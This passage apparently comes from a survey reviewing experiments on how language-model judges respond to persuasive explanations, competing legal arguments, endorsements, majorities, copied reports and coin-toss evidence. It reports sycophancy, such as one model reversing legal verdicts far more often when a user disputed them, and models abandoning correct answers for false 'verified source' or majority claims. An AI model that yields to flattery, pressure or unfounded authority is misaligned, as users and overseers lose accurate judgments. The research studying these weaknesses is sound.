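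Knowing the answer partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. Cai and colleagues wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. Persuasive explanations reduced the rate at which judges rejected these wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Three of the closed models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no drop.

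### Relevance and ornament

The empty explanations, which mentioned "key visual elements" and "spatial arrangement" without naming any, made judges very slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation did not produce the leniency. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", it accepted 10% when they came with an empty explanation and 36% to 39% when they came with a plausible one.

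Mismatched explanations had a larger effect than plausible ones, in the opposite direction. For example, a judge asked about an unrelated chart might read an explanation of Tajikistan's disease statistics. All 14 judges became stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the correct answers. They had been told to judge the answer by the image, which had not changed, although outside an experiment an irrelevant explanation is a fair reason to doubt an answer, since it suggests that whoever gave it was confused. The judges became more or less strict depending on whether the explanation seemed to fit, while d′ stayed about the same.

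More rhetorical techniques were not measurably better at reducing the rejection of wrong answers. Three language models rated how far each explanation tried to persuade by means other than describing the evidence. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between these ratings and the drop in rejection was 0.00. Threats were rated the most rhetorical and reduced rejection by 15.2 points, while packing the explanation with information was rated the least rhetorical and reduced it by 14.4. Storytelling (11.6 points), appeals to what other people think (11.2) and testimonials from non-experts (10.9) all reduced it slightly less than a plain explanation did.

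This suggests that judges respond to support that sounds relevant, and that vividness, emotion and popularity add little once an explanation has such support. *Trust, but Don't Verify* found that impossible statistics similarly made a source more influential. Coherence was the feature of narrative appeal that mattered.

The experiment tested only mild rhetoric, though. Every persuasive explanation had to keep the original evidence and stay within 100 words, which makes it hard to tell a gripping story about reading a bar chart. Average ratings for rhetoric ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. No condition combined strong rhetoric with irrelevant content, so the experiment leaves open whether a moving story could sway a judge by itself.

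A second set of questions, about objects in photographs, provides better evidence that relevance is enough to persuade a judge. Twelve of the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came with no explanation and 57.5% of those that came with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the rejection rate fell to 50.3%. The box only shows where the object is, which is not rhetoric and has no bearing on whether the object is the right answer.

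### The two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. With plain explanations, Gemini's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%.

Gemini's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the explanation was plain, persuasive, a chain of thought or empty. Gemini became slightly more cautious whenever there was extra text, regardless of how well the text supported the answer. This is the pattern to expect from a model that resists plausibility capture, although 6 points is only six answers.

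Luna is a weaker example. Its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, but also by 0.29 with empty ones, so a large part of the improvement can't have come from the content of the explanations. Its d′ started at only about 0.2, which left plenty of room to improve. On the questions about photographs, Luna was captured like most of the others.

### Advocates in hard appeal cases

In these experiments, each model judge saw only one side of the argument. Courts hear at least two sides, and an opposing argument might cancel the effect of a plausible one. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* with 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge had dissented in each appeal, which the researchers took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the case.

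GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge then read the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate, and chose a winner. The researchers tested 20 judges, counting a model run with more reasoning and the same model run with less as two judges.

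Since the advocates were assigned to sides at random, a judge who ignored the arguments should let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the departure from that. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests against each other,

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, p is |75 − 25| / 200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across judges, so the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. Results differed greatly between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

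These scores are somewhat inflated. The formula doesn't account for which advocate is ahead, so chance can only raise the result. With about 100 contests per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would score about 0.04 on average. The lowest scores in the study are about twice this chance level, and the higher ones are well above it.

### Hearing one side or both

A low score can mean that a judge has formed its own view of the case, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. To separate these possibilities, Suttle and Lillis first asked the models to decide each case without any arguments. They then gave each model an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against, sometimes along with its earlier verdict. In another test, they reversed the order of the two sides in contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o.

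| Judge | Persuadability with both sides | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Changed after one argument | Changed after one argument, with its earlier verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
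| Gemini Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 26% | 93% | 69% |

(The Gemini row uses version 3 for the first figure and version 3.1 for the others, because Google had withdrawn version 3 in the meantime.)

The first five judges have nearly the same persuadability, but for opposite reasons. Gemini and GPT-5.1 seldom changed their verdicts. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict most of the time, and reversing the order of the sides changed its decision about half the time. It looked hard to persuade because two opposing arguments moved it about equally. Some of its changes were not due to persuasion. With no arguments, it gave its more common verdict only 72% of the time, so two runs of the same case could disagree up to 40% of the time.

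Suttle and Lillis show that the second argument cancels much of the first one's effect, but this doesn't improve a weak judge's decisions. The results for Qwen3-32B are less discouraging because, although it accepted almost any single argument, it consistently favored the stronger advocates when both sides were present.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its own decision, and 11% of the time otherwise. The argument was the same, so the difference must come from presenting it as a user's disagreement in a conversation. Suttle and Lillis interpret the difference as sycophancy.

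Giving in to a single argument isn't always a mistake, since these were close cases and the argument might contain a point the model had missed. But a skilled advocate can write 300 persuasive words for either side of a close case, so one good argument is weak evidence that its side is right.

### Legal content and rhetorical form

The stronger advocates may have won because they found better legal points or because they presented the same points better. Only better points clearly give a judge more grounds for a decision. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two explanations by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the case.

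In one test, each advocate argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had the summary. The test used two advocates and four judges, and the side with the summary won most contests in all eight pairings of advocate and judge. The margins were small, with win rates from 51% to 68%, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself. The summary helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1 (average win rates of 61% and 54%), as one would expect if GPT-4o was less able to find the points without help.

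Suttle and Lillis calculate that the probability of eight wins out of eight by chance is 0.0039, assuming the eight results are independent. The reported win rates suggest that the four judges assessed the same hundred or so contests for each advocate. If so, a lucky draw of arguments would have affected all four judges' results. The wins are still evidence that content matters, but weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

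Content also doesn't explain most of the gap between advocates. If GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o mainly by thinking of better points, giving both of them the lawyers' points should have narrowed its lead. But averaged over the 20 judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 76% of the time both with and without summaries of the lawyers' points. Something else in the winning arguments must have made the difference. It could be style, or it could be the legal skill of choosing which points to develop in 300 words.

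Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis suggest that models know more American law and can therefore respond better to the substance of an American argument. But there were only five cases from each country, and the two sets may have differed in how much a good argument could change, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Some judges responded to the number of separate points an advocate made, which has little to do with merit. All four versions of Qwen3 favored the advocate who made more points, by up to 59% to 41%, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the one who made fewer.

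### Judging the judge without a correct answer

An answer about an image can be checked against the image, but a hard legal appeal has no comparable check, so a high persuadability score is not in itself an error. Suttle and Lillis argue that judges are bad if they never yield to a good argument or if they always side with the better advocate. The researchers do not claim to know how persuadable a judge should be.

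Researchers can still detect some of a judge's errors without knowing who should have won, by changing something legally irrelevant, such as the order in which the two parties appear on the page. If a case has a right answer and the verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A model that reverses itself in 58% of cases must therefore be wrong in at least 29% of its verdicts, and Gemini, which reverses itself in 11%, in at least 6%. These are minimums because a judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

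A researcher could apply the same test to rhetoric by having GPT-5.1 rewrite GPT-4o's arguments without adding or removing a point. If the new versions won more often, the difference would be due to wording. That might still not mean rhetoric had swayed the judge, because clearer wording can also help a judge understand a point that was already there, much as story order may have helped the students in Pennington and Hastie's murder trial.

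Suttle and Lillis compared model judges with two law graduates, who saw 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose which would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.116, on a scale that measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges had. The model judges also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The model judges may have been responding to something that the graduates thought unimportant, but the graduates agreed so little with each other that it is hard to say the model judges were wrong.

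### Choosing between research proposals

Human judgments make a better standard if researchers first check which ones other experts share. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, did this for proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers in the field gave scores out of five to 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

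The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the choices 60% of the time at its highest level of reasoning and 48% at its lowest. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

This is evidence of weak discrimination between proposals. It doesn't show that rhetoric misled the models, because the experiment didn't vary the rhetoric and a single model wrote all the proposals in the same format. Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to other causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions to ignore this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, but this test covered only 18 pairs.

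The human standard also has limits. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too few resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal, and 17% of the disagreements in those discussions came from one person having misread the proposal.

Later events could provide a standard that doesn't depend on first impressions. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, and the models did badly. The paper suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good research, and they partly reflect social approval, since people cite what others have cited. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals written by models with papers that researchers went on to publish. Experts who did not know which were which rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers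 on presentation and furthest behind on chances of success. A judge who relied on presentation would therefore tend to overrate the models' proposals.

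## Experiments on experts, majorities and source records

An explanation or an argument gives a reader something to check, but an endorsement may consist only of a name, a rank or a number of supporters, so its value as evidence depends on where it came from. Suppose two witnesses disagree about which of two things happened. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. If those records reflect their true accuracy, the first witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.875/0.125, or 7. The second witness's report has a ratio of 1, so it is no more informative than a coin toss, regardless of his job title.

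An endorsement is informative if its source has a good record or has made an independent observation. Status makes an endorsement informative only to the extent that people who have it are right more often. Mere repetition and the user's wishes don't make it informative.

### Relevance and scholarly style

In an early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected passages from real web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether the artificial sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only the text, and recorded its answer. The five models, which included Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early Claude, are long out of date.

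In every model except GPT-4, passages that were closer in subject to the question won much more often. The researchers then had Claude edit some passages. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone either left a passage's chance of winning unchanged or slightly reduced it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening sentence that named the question substantially increased that chance.

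Wan and colleagues concluded that models ignore features that people consider important. This does not make the models worse judges, because an edit that adds references to a passage adds no research. Edits that named the question also add no evidence, but they did influence the models. The passages had no web addresses or dates, so the experiment could not show whether a model would favor a health agency over a blog. A later study, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), reports that models favor information with a named source over information without one.

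### Recognizing a good record and using it

A model might ignore a source's record because it fails to identify the more reliable source, or it might identify that source but not use the information when answering. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests these possibilities separately in 13 models. Its 500 scenarios describe observers who disagree about a fact, such as where something is or who has been assigned a job. In the main test, one observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight.

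In one request, the model had to say which observer had the better record. In a separate request, it had to choose between their accounts. The researchers then swapped the two records, left everything else alone, and measured how far the model's choices moved toward the observer who now had the better one. These are some of the results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the swap (percentage points) |
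|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

GPT-6 Sol always sided with the observer who had the better record, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice, although both models could identify the better record.

Zhang and colleagues do not score these choices as right or wrong, because the scenarios don't establish which account is true. But the better record favors one account by 7 to 1, or by 4 to 1 under a simple Bayesian estimate that allows for how short the records are. If nothing else separates the accounts, the best policy is to follow the better record every time, which would produce an effect of 100 points. A smaller effect is defensible only if something else in the scenario, such as a more recent observation,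 outweighs the records.

That defense doesn't work well for Qwen3.5-27B. Changing the order of the reports in the text moved its choices by 44 points, although that order isn't evidence of who is right. Changing when the events took place moved them by 52 points, which is more reasonable, because a later observation is more likely to describe the current situation. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on when the events took place and hardly at all on the order of the reports.

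The contrast between the Qwen models and GPT-6 Sol may be partly due to their settings, because the researchers ran the Qwen models with reasoning switched off and the commercial models with their providers' usual settings. A forced choice can also hide a change in confidence, since a model whose confidence fell from 95% to 60% would still give the same answer. Recognition was weaker than the table suggests. When the two records were equally good or equally bad, Qwen3.8-27B identified them as equal no more than 3% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-6 Sol. The Qwen models could still use the records to some extent, since two of them responded much more once the researchers restated the facts and added a rule for weighing them.

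### Repeated and independent reports

Zhang and colleagues also built up the support for a claim in steps. They repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave the second speaker an observation of their own. The table shows how far each step moved the models' choices, in percentage points:

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
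|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

Only the last step adds evidence, and it had the largest effect in every model that gave enough valid answers to measure. These models were therefore responding to more than how often a claim was repeated. Repetition still moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the opposite direction, although it gave no reason to move either way.

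The scenarios told the models where each observation came from. News articles often don't, and Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, matched 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 articles to a near-copy from another outlet. They then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation, using 80 false claims about invented people. The reports carried the names of different invented outlets, and a model had to say whether each claim was true. The table shows how often it accepted a false one:

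| | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as strong confirmation. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones. In signal detection terms, the copies lowered the models' criterion for accepting claims but did not help them tell true claims from false ones.

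Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note, although following it makes the model look like the best judge. The note gave it a reason to ignore two of the three reports, but it disbelieved all of them. Three reprints of one story provide only as much evidence as one report, so the model's acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. Instead, the rate fell to zero, and the model called the claim false in 90% of cases.

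Models can also fail to apply what they know about shared origins. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a paper on a clinical trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When asked which of two other papers came from an independent trial, the model answered correctly all ten times. When asked in separate conversations to combine the first paper with another about the same trial, it marked the second as independent corroboration all five times. It made the same mistake with treatments for asthma and kidney disease. Because the researchers repeated identical prompts, these fifteen responses cover only three distinct cases. The question about independence also drew the model's attention to a distinction it might not otherwise have considered.

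A second report from the same source, such as a second paper on the same trial, can still add evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much. Suppose each report is right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.86, and three reports from one source agree. If their errors are unrelated, their combined ratio is 1.86 cubed, or 6.4. As the correlation between the reports rises to 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the combined ratio falls to 2.9, 2.2 and 1.9. Counting each source once is therefore exactly right only when the extra reports are pure copies.

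Shao and colleagues told two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, how accurate a set of reports was and how closely the reports' errors were related. When the errors were unrelated, both models gave almost exactly the right probabilities. After an instruction to count each source once, however, they discarded four of the six reports, which made their probabilities wrong by about 21 percentage points (root mean squared error).

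### Rank and expertise

Most endorsements state the endorser's title rather than their track record. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. A line after each question gave the opinion, without reasons, of someone at one of four ranks. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician.

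Endorsements usually had more effect when they came from people of higher rank. One version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of the questions in a medical dataset correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points.

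Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but deferring to the physician would often be a good policy. With the physician's endorsement, the model was right 92.4% of the time when the physician was right and 18.7% when the physician was wrong. The endorsements would therefore improve its accuracy as long as the physician was right more than 48% of the time, which most physicians could probably manage on a medical exam. They misled the model because the researchers made the physician wrong as often as right, and the model had no way to detect this.

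The study also reports that reasoning models were about as susceptible as other models. However, the researchers took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, without letting it write anything first. One of the reasoning models scored 25.7% on the same medical questions with no endorsement, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The results therefore don't show how these models would respond to an expert if they could reason before answering.

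### Deference to sources and agreement with users

Agreeing with a user and deferring to an outside source look alike when both lead to the same wrong answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared the two on trivia questions. A note attributed the wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and to be "pretty sure". With the verified source, seven of the eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. Most models yielded less to the user, but OLMo-2 responded similarly to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

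The two notes differed in tone as well as source, since only the user sounded uncertain. Kumar and Chopra therefore tried a version that named each speaker and then quoted the same claim. The verified source still had more influence, by 20 to 50 points in the three models they tested. Part of this difference may reflect expertise, because the source was now called a "verified expert source" and the other speaker only "the user". Even so, the results show that a model with a low score on a sycophancy test may still follow a misleading document. The researchers' experiments on the models' internal activity also support this conclusion, because they reduced one kind of compliance much more than the other.

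Whether a model should defer to a verified source depends on who verified it. If the system running the model has checked the source, the source's report may deserve more weight than the model's own memory. But anyone can put the word "verified" on a web page, even next to a false claim. The study counted only questions that a model had already answered correctly, so its percentages measure the harm done by deference but not how many mistakes a good source would have corrected.

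### False majorities

Majorities influence models as well, but much more on some questions than on others. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, had five models act as judges on two kinds of task. In one, they chose between two responses, and the correct choice was the one that people had preferred. In the other, they answered factual questions with ten options. The researchers added a false statement that most people favored a wrong answer or, in a separate test, that an authority supported it. The table averages the change in accuracy over four datasets of each kind, in percentage points:

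| Model | Majority, preferences | Majority, facts | Authority, preferences | Authority, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7 | −1 | +5 | −7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −37 | +1 | −1 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model based on Llama 3.3 | −28 | −3 | +3 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −3 | 0 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | −21 | −2 | +3 | −11 |

This difference makes some sense, because the models gave each kind of endorsement more weight where it would normally be more informative. When the task is to predict which response people prefer, a report of what most people prefer is almost the answer itself. It is much weaker evidence about a chemistry problem, where an expert's opinion should count for more.

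On the preference tasks, false majorities reduced the accuracy of reasoning models less than that of ordinary models from the same families in seven of eight comparisons. This suggests some improvement, although Wang and colleagues write that the reasoning models were no more robust. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, resisted best. In some of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 began with its own assessment and then changed its standards until the majority's choice looked right, much as some of Asch's students decided that the group must have seen the lines correctly.

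Differences of a few points could easily be noise. Even with no false statement added, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76% on chemistry in the majority experiment and 91% in the authority experiment.

### Spiritual and scientific testimony

A source's good record on one subject may not be evidence of its reliability on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) asked six models about an invented village where two people, Oren and Teo, had forecast the river's level for 20 weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorsed explanations of other events, for example attributing a recurring fever either to conditions in the goat pens or to the spirits of the burial ground.

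The models rated how likely each explanation was to be true. The table shows how much higher the rating was when the better forecaster endorsed the explanation than when the worse one did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last two columns, the models answered as lifelong residents of a village where people take spirits to exist:

| Model | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, as a resident | Spiritual cause, as a resident |
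|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Bayes' rule predicts part of the gap in the first two columns. The spiritual explanations had ratings between 0 and 7 before anyone endorsed them. An endorsement strong enough to raise a probability from 40% to 60% has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, which would raise 5% only to about 11%. The resident version addresses this because its spiritual explanations started between 26 and 63. In that version, the gap closed for Qwen3.5-27B but remained large for the Claude models and GPT-5. Llama 3.3 used the record for new river forecasts and for almost nothing else.

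The remaining gap looks more like a reasonable limit on expertise than a bias against spiritual claims. Someone who predicts a river well has shown skill with rivers, and perhaps care and honesty, but nothing that bears on whether the dead cause fevers. Forecasting a river isn't evidence of medical knowledge either, so it is surprising that the record added about 20 to 30 points to most models' belief in the goat-pen explanation.

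All six models gave the better forecaster's record less weight on natural causes, by about 5 to 18 points, when he credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post. His forecasts were just as accurate, but the models had to judge his explanations, and a person can forecast well while being wrong about why. Among the models answering as residents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave his record more weight on spiritual causes when he credited the spirit (20.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the measuring post). That is sensible if a spirit really was his source, though Guan collected only one response to each prompt in this version. DeepSeek-V3's behavior is harder to defend, because the river record raised its belief in real-world religious claims by 31.5 points.

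Guan also used two profound-sounding but meaningless statements from an earlier experiment in 24 countries. People found them more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader (4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale), but the models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons. When Guan wrote similar nonsense in the vocabulary of physics, the models preferred the scientist in ten of twelve. People seem to have trusted scientists on any subject, while the models favored the speaker whose role fitted the words. Neither is a good reason to believe a meaningless statement, and the models' preference resembles the appeal of a coherent story.

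### Errors a model already finds likely

A source's influence also depends on what the model would have answered without it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. For many such problems, they sampled a model's answers to find its most common mistake. They then presented that mistake as a tool's result or a user's claim, and compared the model's response with its response to other wrong answers about as far from the correct answer.

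All nine models tested on arithmetic accepted their own common mistake more often than other wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B accepted its common mistake 65% of the time and other wrong answers 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted theirs 99% of the time, but they also accepted about two-thirds of the other wrong answers.

This is not in itself a bias, because an answer that already seems likely needs less evidence. In logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, Kawada and Kellis describe the change as

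log odds after the report = w × log odds before the report + effect of the report

where the odds compare the reported answer with the correct one. Bayes' rule requires a w of 1. The models' values were between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their own initial view too little weight, not too much. The weight was lower still when a tool reported the answer (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user did (0.30 to 0.85). Users could gain some of the tool's influence by writing "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is", although nothing in the conversation confirmed that a calculator existed.

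A reasoner should also be more careful about a report that matches a familiar mistake. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong numbers. It is then 900 times as likely to report 137 if the answer is 137 as if the answer is 127 (0.9/(0.1 × 0.01)). If half of the tool's errors on this problem are 137, the ratio is only 18. Agreement between a model and a tool is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistake, just as it is between witnesses who have talked to each other. A tool that shares a model's common errors will therefore mislead it more often than a tool that is wrong just as often in other ways.

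Models could sometimes detect these errors but adopted them anyway. In one set of puzzles, models had to mark several statements true or false so that a list of conditions held. When asked only to check a wrong solution, they often rejected it. When a tool or a user gave them the rejected solutions during solving, they adopted between 93% and 100% of them. However, the checking and the solving took place in separate conversations, so the models may have adopted these solutions without checking them.

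## Comparing models' changes of belief with probability theory

A researcher who swaps two sources' records knows how strong those records are as evidence. For most stories and endorsements, that strength is unknown, so an experiment can show that a story changed a model's judgment without showing whether the change was too large. Researchers who want to measure the size of an error therefore often start with something whose probabilities they can calculate, such as a coin toss.

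### Strength and weight

Suppose one coin of unknown bias lands heads once in two tosses, and another lands heads 20 times in 40. The best guess for the next toss is 50% in both cases, but the second guess is based on much more evidence. If each coin then lands heads again, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should raise the estimate to 60% for the first coin and only 51% for the second. The proportion of heads is the strength of the evidence, meaning how far it points in one direction, and the number of tosses is its weight.

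The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that people focus too much on the strength of evidence and too little on its weight. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where strength is how warm the praise is and weight is how credible the writer is.

An earlier report by Tversky, also called *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), includes a draft of their experiments. They told 16 Stanford students about a coin that lands on one side three times in five when spun, without saying which side. The students saw the results of some spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favored heads. Each head is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as probable if the coin favors heads as if it favors tails, and each tail cancels one head. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins are equally strong evidence, because heads lead by five in both.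 The likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the right answer in both cases is about 88%. The students' median answer was 92.5% for the five spins and 60% for the 33.

In another experiment in the draft, fifty students made a mistake similar to the one people make with a patient's testimonial. They learned that a coin had landed heads 7 times in 12, and judged whether it was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. If the only other type lands heads 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the right answer is 54%. If the other type lands heads 25% of the time, the ratio is about 20 and the right answer is 95%. The students' median answers were 55% in the first case and 65% in the second, so they had mostly judged how well the spins fitted the type they were asked about.

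### What a belief is worth in observations

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep track of weight. They gave a model the results of some coin tosses, added new ones, and measured how much its prediction changed.

An ideal observer provides the standard. Suppose the observer's starting opinion is worth w₀ tosses, of which α₀ count as heads. (For someone who treats every bias as equally likely, these are 2 and 1.) The observer sees n tosses with a proportion π of heads, then m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is

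p = (α₀ + nπ + mκ) / (w₀ + n + m)

Li and colleagues varied π and κ, and fitted a line to the model's answers:

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a is how much the old tosses still affect the prediction, and S is how much the new ones do. For the ideal observer, a is n/(w₀ + n + m) and S is m/(w₀ + n + m). Dividing one by the other leaves n/m, and multiplying by m gives the number of old tosses:

w = m·a/S = n

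For any other observer, w is the number of new tosses that carry the same weight as the old belief. In an example with invented answers, a model reads 64 tosses and then 16 new ones. Changing the old tosses from 25% to 75% heads raises its final estimate by 25 percentage points, so a is 0.25/0.50, or 0.5. Making the same change to the new tosses raises it by 12.5 points, so S is 0.25. Then w is 16 × 0.5/0.25, or 32, so the model has given the 64 old tosses the weight of 32 new ones. The measure still works for a model that keeps all its estimates too close to 50%, because this shrinks a and S by the same factor.

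The researchers tested nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. They gave each model the 64 tosses either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts, both of which provide the same evidence. They also asked for the estimate in two ways, as the number of heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or as the probability of heads on the next one. The table shows how many new tosses the 64 old ones were worth to six of the models, a figure that should be 64 in every case.

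| Model | List, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as worth 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question mattered even when someone told the model the coin's bias. When asked about the next 100 tosses, one model kept to the stated bias whatever the new tosses showed, but when asked about the next toss, it treated the stated bias as worth 54 tosses.

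These errors can stay hidden until new evidence arrives. Li and colleagues selected cases where a model gave almost the same estimate after a list as after a summary, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In a fifth model, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list.

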